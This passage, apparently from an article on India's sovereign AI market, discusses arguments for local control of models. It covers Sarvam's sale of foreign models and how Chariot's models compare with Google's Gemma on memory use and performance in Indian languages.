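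The other argument is local control. After the US government had Anthropic block foreign users in June, Ganesh Ramakrishnan, BharatGen's founding director, told Shaastra that India must control the data, the architecture, the training process and the values a model acquires in its final training. Downloading a foreign model protects only against a sudden loss of access.

Many customers may be content with that lesser protection. *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) describes how Sarvam sells local deployment along with its own models, and *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* (Bordoloi, 2026) discusses its decision to offer Chinese ones too. If India's best-known developer of sovereign models finds it worthwhile to sell foreign ones, Indian buyers probably care more about where a model runs and how well it works than about who trained it.

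This makes downloadable foreign models such as Gemma Chariot's strongest competitors. They can run on Indian machines, most are free to license, and at least two of them do well on Indian languages. Chariot's largest model needs less than half the memory Gemma does, and its smallest fits on devices with too little memory for Gemma's 26-billion-parameter version. But Google also makes smaller versions, so Chariot's developer would have to show that its models answer better in Marathi or Odia than a Google model of the same size on the same phone.
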